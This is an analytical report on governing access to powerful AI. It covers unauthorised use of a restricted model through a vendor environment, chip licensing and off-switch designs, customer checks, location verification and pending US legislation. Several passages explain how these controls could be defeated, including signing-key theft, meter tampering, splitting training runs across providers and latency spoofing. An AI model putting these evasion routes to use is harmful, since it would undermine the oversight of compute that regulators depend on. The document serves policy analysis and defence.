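The best-known breach of a restricted AI programme began on the day the programme opened. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model for defensive work. Anthropic withheld the model from general release because Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown weaknesses in widely used software during testing, including in every major operating system and web browser. Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft were among the first partners, and about 40 other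 organisations also got access.

Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a small group of unauthorised people had been using Anthropic's Mythos model since its announcement. They belonged to a private channel on Discord, a messaging service, where members collect information about unreleased AI models. They showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* describes their stated motive as curiosity. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they had not used the model for cyberattacks. Both articles rely on Bloomberg's reporting, so neither independently confirms it.

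The access came through an outside contractor's systems. Someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor appears to have helped. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence that the access had spread beyond that environment or affected its core systems.

According to the published account, a contractor had legitimate access to Anthropic's models, and people not covered by that access were able to use it. The account mentions no forged credential or false application. The breach most closely resembles diversion, although the insider's exact role is unclear. Vetting the organisations in Project Glasswing more thoroughly would not have helped if the weak point was a supplier outside the project. Criminals in other markets have also turned to theft and insiders where forgery would not work.

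The case also shows that a credential can be valuable to people who don't expect to earn anything from it. If Anthropic had based its estimate of the risk on likely resale prices, it would have overlooked this group. The model seems to have attracted them because it was new and hardly anyone could use it. Secrecy and exclusivity may therefore lead more people, at least among enthusiasts, to try to get a credential improperly.

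One group is not enough to establish a general pattern. Its members were already looking for unreleased models and might have tried a less dangerous one just as quickly. Their stated motive is hard to verify, since people who had used the model for hacking would have a strong reason to deny it.

### More partners, more ways in

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". He thought thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have got in, which is a guess. If hobbyists got in, a capable intelligence service probably could have too, but this does not show that one did.

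His point about the number of partners is stronger. If each partner independently has a 2% chance of leaking access in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 64% with 50 partners and 98% with 200. For the overall risk to stay at 64% with 200 partners, each partner's risk would have to fall to about 0.5%.

The programme did grow by about that much. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the programme started with around 50 partners and that new members had to meet security criteria. The programme exists to protect software, and a larger one protects more of it. Anthropic evidently judged this worth the additional exposure.

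Project Glasswing's members have since moved to the Specialized Access tier, which allows each organisation up to 25 users. If that limit applied to all 200 organisations, at most 5,000 people would have access. Red Team and Specialized Access also require background checks and devices that the organisation controls. These rules make leaks less likely, partly by limiting how many people have access. But they apply to customers, and the Mythos breach came through one of Anthropic's suppliers.

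### Fraud that companies do not see

Anthropic detected the distillation campaigns itself, from the volume and repetitiveness of the requests. The Mythos group kept using the model for two weeks and then showed it to journalists, which a group that wanted to attack a bank would not have done. Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating a report, but did not say whether it had noticed anything earlier.

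The published cases probably overstate the share of fraud that is commercial and large, because methods that look for bulk activity mostly find bulk activity. Anthropic describes similar requests arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Someone who wants help with a single weapon or a single break-in may need only a few conversations, which would not produce that pattern. Other safeguards might catch them, but they would probably not appear in a count of suspicious accounts.

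Companies also choose what to publish about breaches. A disclosure can warn customers and support a policy that the company favours, but it can embarrass the company and frighten investors. A developer that reports many breaches may have worse security than its competitors, or it may be better at detecting breaches and more willing to disclose them.

Ansari's assessment of 20 ways to govern the use of AI models gives some idea of how far detection can be trusted. Fifteen rely on technology that commercial providers already use, but Ansari judges them ready only against users of low to medium capability, and only if the organisation running the model cooperates. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

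Undercover tests like GAO's would reveal some of what companies miss. Shah and colleagues recommend giving those who test a model's safeguards extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker may try much harder than the testers do. The same reasoning applies to tests of how companies vet customers.

Developers could also compare what they have found. Suppose one company has identified 24,000 fraudulent accounts belonging to a network. A cloud provider, working separately, identifies 10,000, including 6,000 that the company had already found. The company has therefore found 60% of the provider's sample. If it has found the same share of the whole network, this suggests a total of around 40,000 accounts, including 16,000 that the company has not found. The estimate assumes that the two searches were independent. If both tended to find the same carelessly run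 accounts, the true total would be higher.

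## Design studies of chip licences and compute checks

A smuggled AI chip works as well in China as in Texas, and a fraudulent account works until somebody at the company notices it. Some researchers have therefore proposed chips that would stop working unless a regulator kept renewing their licences. Others have proposed checking who rents computing power and where the chips are. Most of the evidence comes from design studies, which can show that a defence makes sense in theory. The finished chips do not exist, so nobody has tested them against real attackers.

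### A licence that the chip reads

The basic idea is called offline licensing, and *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) develops a simple version. The licence is a small file that lists how much the chip may compute, which chip it is for, and the licence number. The regulator signs the file with its private key. The chip stores the matching public key and uses it to check the signature, but the public key cannot be used to sign new licences.

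When the chip starts up or runs out of allowance, it looks for a new licence and goes through four steps:

1. It checks the signature, which rules out invented licences and altered ones.
2. It compares the device number in the licence with its own, so that one licence cannot run thousands of chips.
3. It checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, so that nobody can use a licence twice.
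4. It records the licence number, adds the allowance and starts work. When the allowance reaches zero, it stops and looks for another licence.

Petrie measures the allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. His example licence allows 10¹⁵ of them, which would last a little under six days on a chip running nonstop at two billion cycles a second.

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, report on a workshop discussion of the same scheme. They add that the meter could count energy or data transfers instead, and that an unlicensed chip could slow down rather than stop. They stress that this licence is unrelated to the export licence a seller needs.

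In these designs, the regulator is the issuer, the chip's owner is the holder and the chip is the verifier. This is awkward because the holder owns the verifier. An owner who cannot forge a signature may instead tamper with the meter, the memory or the part that halts the chip.

One practical difficulty is keeping the record of past licences somewhere the chip's owner cannot rewrite it. Petrie suggests using tiny fuses that a chip can blow only once, but an existing chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used up one fuse and the chip had 100, licences would have to last about 18 days each to cover five years, so the regulator could not issue very short ones.

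A smuggler with a licensed chip would need to keep getting new licences, probably by lying to the regulator. This is still fraudulent issuance, but repeated lies are harder to sustain than a single lie on an end-user certificate. If an inspector found that the chips were missing, the regulator could stop renewing their licences, and the chips would soon stop working wherever they were.

### What exists so far

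Parts of such a system are already on the market, but the complete system is not.

| Component | State of development |
|---|---|
| Check that a chip loads only its manufacturer's signed software, and no outdated version | Built into Nvidia's H100 |
| Counters for operations, data transfers and power | Built into the H100, mainly for debugging |
| Paid licences that unlock features of a chip | On sale as Intel On Demand |
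| AI chip that needs a regulator's licence to run | Design only, without a working prototype |
| Off-switch made of thousands of circuits | Design only |
| Separate processor that enforces rules on an AI chip | Design only |

In 2024, Petrie thought that a proof of concept would take about three months and that existing chips could support licences within a year through an update to their firmware, the basic software that controls a chip. Progress has been slower. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms and puts licences enforced by hardware among those that still need research and have no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that.

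Older chips would keep working without a licence in the meantime, like Australia's old banknotes. A firmware update could partly fix this, but an owner who plans to break the rules has no reason to install it. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easy access to future chips. Neither incentive would matter much to a smuggler, who probably has no warranty.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

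In the firmware design, defeating a single check could unlock the whole chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading the check across thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block performs a simple but essential task, such as adding numbers or routing data, only if it has recently received a valid licence.

A block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the regulator. The regulator signs a licence for that number and sends it back. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance, which falls with every operation and returns to zero whenever the power goes off. An old licence can't be reused because it was signed for an earlier number. Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new number would match an earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁵. The block doesn't need a record of past licences,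 and it holds only the public key, so it contains no secret that an owner could extract.

To defeat this design, an attacker would have to disable most or all of the blocks without damaging the chip, whereas attackers usually need to find only one weakness. Suppose the chip has 10,000 blocks and an attack on any one of them works 99.9% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them work is about 1 in 22,000.

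If every block had the same design flaw, a single discovery could defeat them all, so the attempts would not be independent. Petrie therefore proposes putting several kinds of block on each chip, with different signature algorithms and some with no cryptography. NIST said on 3 December 2026 that it had assessed recent research on cryptographic security and remained confident in its standards. The mixture is still sensible, because a manufacturer cannot replace an algorithm built into a chip's circuits if somebody breaks it years later.

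Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use roughly 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough. Smartcards and payment terminals need extra circuits to resist physical attacks, and 40,000 transistors looks tight once a designer adds them.

Another proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would place a second processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor all the chip's instructions and data. This processor could enforce more detailed rules than an off-switch, for instance by counting the computation in a training run or proving which data went into it. If someone opened the enclosure, the processor would erase its secrets and could permanently disable the chip. Ansari considers the enclosure easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks, but it is a single point of failure. Nobody has published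 an estimate of how much it would slow the chip down.

### Which attackers each protection could stop

Ansari argues that calling a chip "tamper-proof" means little without saying who is tampering with it, and sorts attackers into three tiers.

| Attacker | Most realistic threat | Protection that Ansari judges adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Companies avoiding licence costs or reporting | Exploiting weak software checks or disguising their work | Signed firmware and properly enforced start-up checks, which some chips already have |
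| Well-funded private groups in permissive countries | Physical attacks on selected chips | Hardening that makes an attack cost more than compliance |
| States with specialised laboratories | A hidden weakness added during design or manufacture | Inspections, chip registries and dissection of sample chips, so that tampering leaves evidence |

This is an engineering version of value-proportional verification, in which protection increases with the attacker's resources. For states, however, Ansari recommends aiming to detect tampering, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspections of nuclear material do, rather than building an even stronger lock to prevent it. A state that has signed a treaty may care about getting caught, but an openly hostile one may not, and evidence of tampering would not stop it from using the chips.

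O'Gara and colleagues use a related classification that also considers whether attackers mind being discovered. An attacker with a large budget and a reputation to protect may be easier to deter than a poorer one with nothing to lose.

The tiers would be hard to put into practice because manufacturers make the same chip for many customers. A chipmaker has to decide how much hardening to add before it knows who will end up with the chip, whereas a bank can check some customers more closely than others. The hardware must therefore be hardened against the most capable attacker likely to obtain many of the chips. Regulators could still adjust the licence to the customer, for example by giving a little-known company one week at a time and an established one a month.

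Existing hardware gives reason for caution about the upper tiers. Researchers have repeatedly published attacks on the protected areas that commercial processors use for attestation, in which a chip produces signed reports about its own identity or state. Ansari adds that these products are generally not meant to protect against sophisticated physical attacks.

### Breaking one chip and stealing the key

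Frontier training needs thousands of chips, which helps the defender because the cost of breaking into chips rises in proportion to their number. Petrie designed the off-switch mainly against a secret private project with $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Such a group could spend no more than $100,000 on each chip, and less after paying for the chips themselves. The defender could therefore tolerate a successful attack that takes a laboratory several weeks per chip.

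Stealing the regulator's signing key is a one-time cost, after which the thief can sign licences for every chip that accepts the key. The figures below are invented and based on a cost of $10,000 to break into a chip and $50 million to steal the key.

| Chips unlocked | Cost of breaking into each chip | Cost of stealing the key | Cost of the key per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 million | $50 million | $50,000 |
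| 5,000 | $50 million | $50 million | $10,000 |
| 10,000 | $100 million | $50 million | $5,000 |
| 100,000 | $1 billion | $50 million | $500 |
| 450,000 | $4.5 billion | $50 million | $111 |

The number of chips in the last row is plausible. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

Suppose an unlicensed user gains $5,000 from getting one chip to work. Breaking into chips one at a time loses money however many he has, but stealing the key makes money once he can use it on more than 10,000 chips. He does not need to own them all, because he can sell licences to others, as Fox Tempest sold signatures to malware developers.

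The issuer must protect its key according to the total value of everything the key can authorise, including future licences, and should add the harm to the public if that is greater than the thief's gain. If each licence is worth $5,000 and a million chips accept the key, the key could be worth up to $5 billion. A regulator that looked only at the value of each licence would value the key at $5,000.

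Other one-time attacks need the same treatment. Theft of the manufacturer's firmware-signing key is just as dangerous, because the thief could make altered firmware look genuine. A dishonest employee might do the same without stealing the key. Petrie also warns that owners could exploit a flaw in one firmware release indefinitely on chips that never receive a later update. The hidden manufacturing weakness in Ansari's top tier could affect an entire production run.

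### How the designs protect the signing key

Petrie's main answer is to require several parties, each with its own key, to approve each licence. Suppose each of three regulators has a 10% chance of losing its key to a thief. With one regulator in charge, the risk that thieves can forge a licence is 10%. If any two of the three must sign, it falls to 2.8%, and if all three must sign, to 0.1%. These figures assume that the thefts are independent, and the risk would be much higher if all three regulators had bought the same faulty equipment.

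If each regulator is unavailable 5% of the time, requiring all three to sign would block licences 14% of the time, compared with 0.7% under the two-of-three rule. A regulator might also withhold its signature for political reasons.

The off-switch study adds special hardware for storing keys, strict physical security and separate keys for different batches of chips. With ten keys for the million chips in the example, each key would be worth at most $500 million. The benefit disappears if all ten are stored in the same vault.

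A regulator can easily revoke a chip's permission by not renewing its licence, but revoking a stolen signing key is much harder. In the firmware design, the manufacturer could send out an update with a new public key, but owners who had bought licences from the thief would not install it. The off-switch builds the public key permanently into the circuit so that owners cannot replace it, but this also stops the regulator from replacing it. Those chips would accept the thief's signature for the rest of their working lives, so a failure of the other protections could not be corrected.

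Short validity limits the damage when a regulator grants a licence by mistake. If licences last a week, a chip will stop within about a week of the regulator discovering the fraud, unless the owner has saved up extra licences. Under the firmware design, regulators could prevent stockpiling by issuing new licences only after receiving attestation that the owner has used the old ones. Short validity does not help against someone with the signing key, who can issue a new licence every week.

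### Checks on customers

A US executive order of 2023 required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, until it was revoked in January 2025. For people who buy chips rather than rent them, Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, compare checks that could be in place within about a year. Their ratings of these checks are judgements, not measured success rates.

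| Check | Rated effectiveness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | People can forge documents |
| Comparing the stated use with the customer's business | Low | Depends on public records |
| Stronger know-your-customer checks | Medium | Works before the sale, not after it |
| Auditing how much computing power each cloud customer gets | Medium | Auditors need access to the provider's records |
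| Visiting the data centre | High | Needs many inspectors |
| Asking the buyer to return randomly chosen chips | High | Disrupts honest buyers |
| Measuring how fast a chip responds | High | Reveals little while chips are in transit or storage |

Even a check with a low rating can be worth making if it is cheap. For example, comparing the order with the customer's business might have raised questions about the estate agency that allegedly bought AI chips in Tampa. Stronger know-your-customer checks search company filings for hidden links to banned organisations, but they are less likely to expose a new front company whose filings contain no such links.

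Return requests could expose a replica server that might pass a visual count, because its owner could not send back a working chip. If a buyer had secretly sold 10% of its chips, a request for 20 chosen at random would have an 88% chance of including at least one of the missing chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security is too small to do all this. The administration has requested $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald say this would not fully meet the need. They would give much of the work to exporters and accredited private auditors. No accreditation system exists yet, and an auditor paid by the exporter would have a reason to inspect less thoroughly.

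Auditing how much computing power each customer uses is meant to reveal who is training large models. A provider can add up each customer's chip-hours without seeing any code or data. Ansari describes a proposal for warnings when a customer reaches a set fraction of the legal threshold. But each provider sees only the usage on its own chips. If the warning came at half the threshold, a developer could split a run at the threshold evenly among three providers without triggering it. According to one analysis that Ansari cites, the training of BLOOM, an open language model, could in theory pass as 58 separate jobs.

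As with small orders of radioactive material, the solution is to keep a running total across all sellers. For cloud computing, the total would have to count all purchases by the same real owner, since a developer could use a different company name with each provider. Know-your-customer checks and audits therefore depend on each other.

Splitting a training run across distant sites used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange so much data. Newer methods need far less communication, and start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Ansari notes it is unclear whether these methods can scale to the largest models.

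Providers could also look for signs of AI training in a customer's use of power and networks. Software has recognised training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who were trying to disguise their work.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A location check works because no signal travels faster than light. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its own private key, and the server measures the delay. Light covers about 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Combining measurements from several servers can narrow down the area.

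Location estimates are less precise because internet traffic takes indirect routes and gets delayed. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a banned country if its reply is too slow to rule that out. Unusually fast connections are a greater concern, because a server calibrated for ordinary delays would underestimate its distance from the chip. Taking many measurements from many servers would make this harder to exploit. The check also fails if an owner copies the chip's private key to a device somewhere else, but if every chip has a different key, the owner has to repeat the work for each one.

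The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for advanced chips sent abroad. The original bill, *Chip Security Act* (2025), required location verification within 180 days of becoming law. A July 2025 revision, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also allowed regular audits at the buyer's premises, or certificates from American companies that kept control of their chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026 that gives the Commerce Department up to a year.

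The measure would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators planned to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed, but Congress had yet to pass the package.

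That choice could make the law much weaker than its name suggests. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's version accepts "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case allegedly passed this kind of audit. The Commerce Department would decide which mechanisms to require, so the law's value would depend heavily on whether the department insisted on surprise inspections or response-time checks.

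The chip industry has questioned whether tracking is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But on 30 November the company announced that it would require some foreign cloud customers to install software that can track its chips for US government audits. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible in general, although software that works for cooperative customers may not work against smugglers.

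### Privacy, cost and kill switches

Chip owners worry that any channel out of the chip could leak trade secrets. The off-switch would have to send about 10 kilobytes of random numbers for each round of licences, which may be unacceptable in a data centre deliberately cut off from the internet. The usual reply is to collect as little information as possible. A location check needs only a signed response and a time, and an audit of chip-hours does not need the customer's data. More ambitious checks, such as proving what went into a training run, would need more information. Ansari concludes that perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible.

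The direct cost of location checks appears small. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would require $12 million in federal spending from 2026 to 2031, excluding companies' own spending. Errors could be more expensive than either. If 0.1% of daily licence renewals failed, a cluster of 10,000 chips would lose ten chips a day, and a training run might have to pause each time.

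A system that can switch off chips also gives attackers a new target. Someone who destroyed every copy of the signing keys could permanently disable all the chips that depended on them. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, although each backup must also be protected from theft. Licences that last several days would allow time to restore a broken connection, but hospitals and power companies that relied on AI could still lose access to it if the repair took longer.

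The hardest objection is that a government that can disable chips anywhere has power over every country that buys them, and few countries would willingly give the United States that power. Supporters reply that approval could require a majority of participating governments, so no single one could turn off another's computers. Ansari points out that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail. A location check is easier to accept because it can show where a chip is without being able to disable it.

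O'Gara and colleagues also argue that importing countries could gain from these checks. If exporters could verify where chips were, they would have less need to restrict sales to countries that smugglers use as stopovers. The United States might relax its licence rule of November 2026 if location checks were reliable, but O'Gara and colleagues concede that governments might need extremely high confidence in the technology before loosening existing controls.
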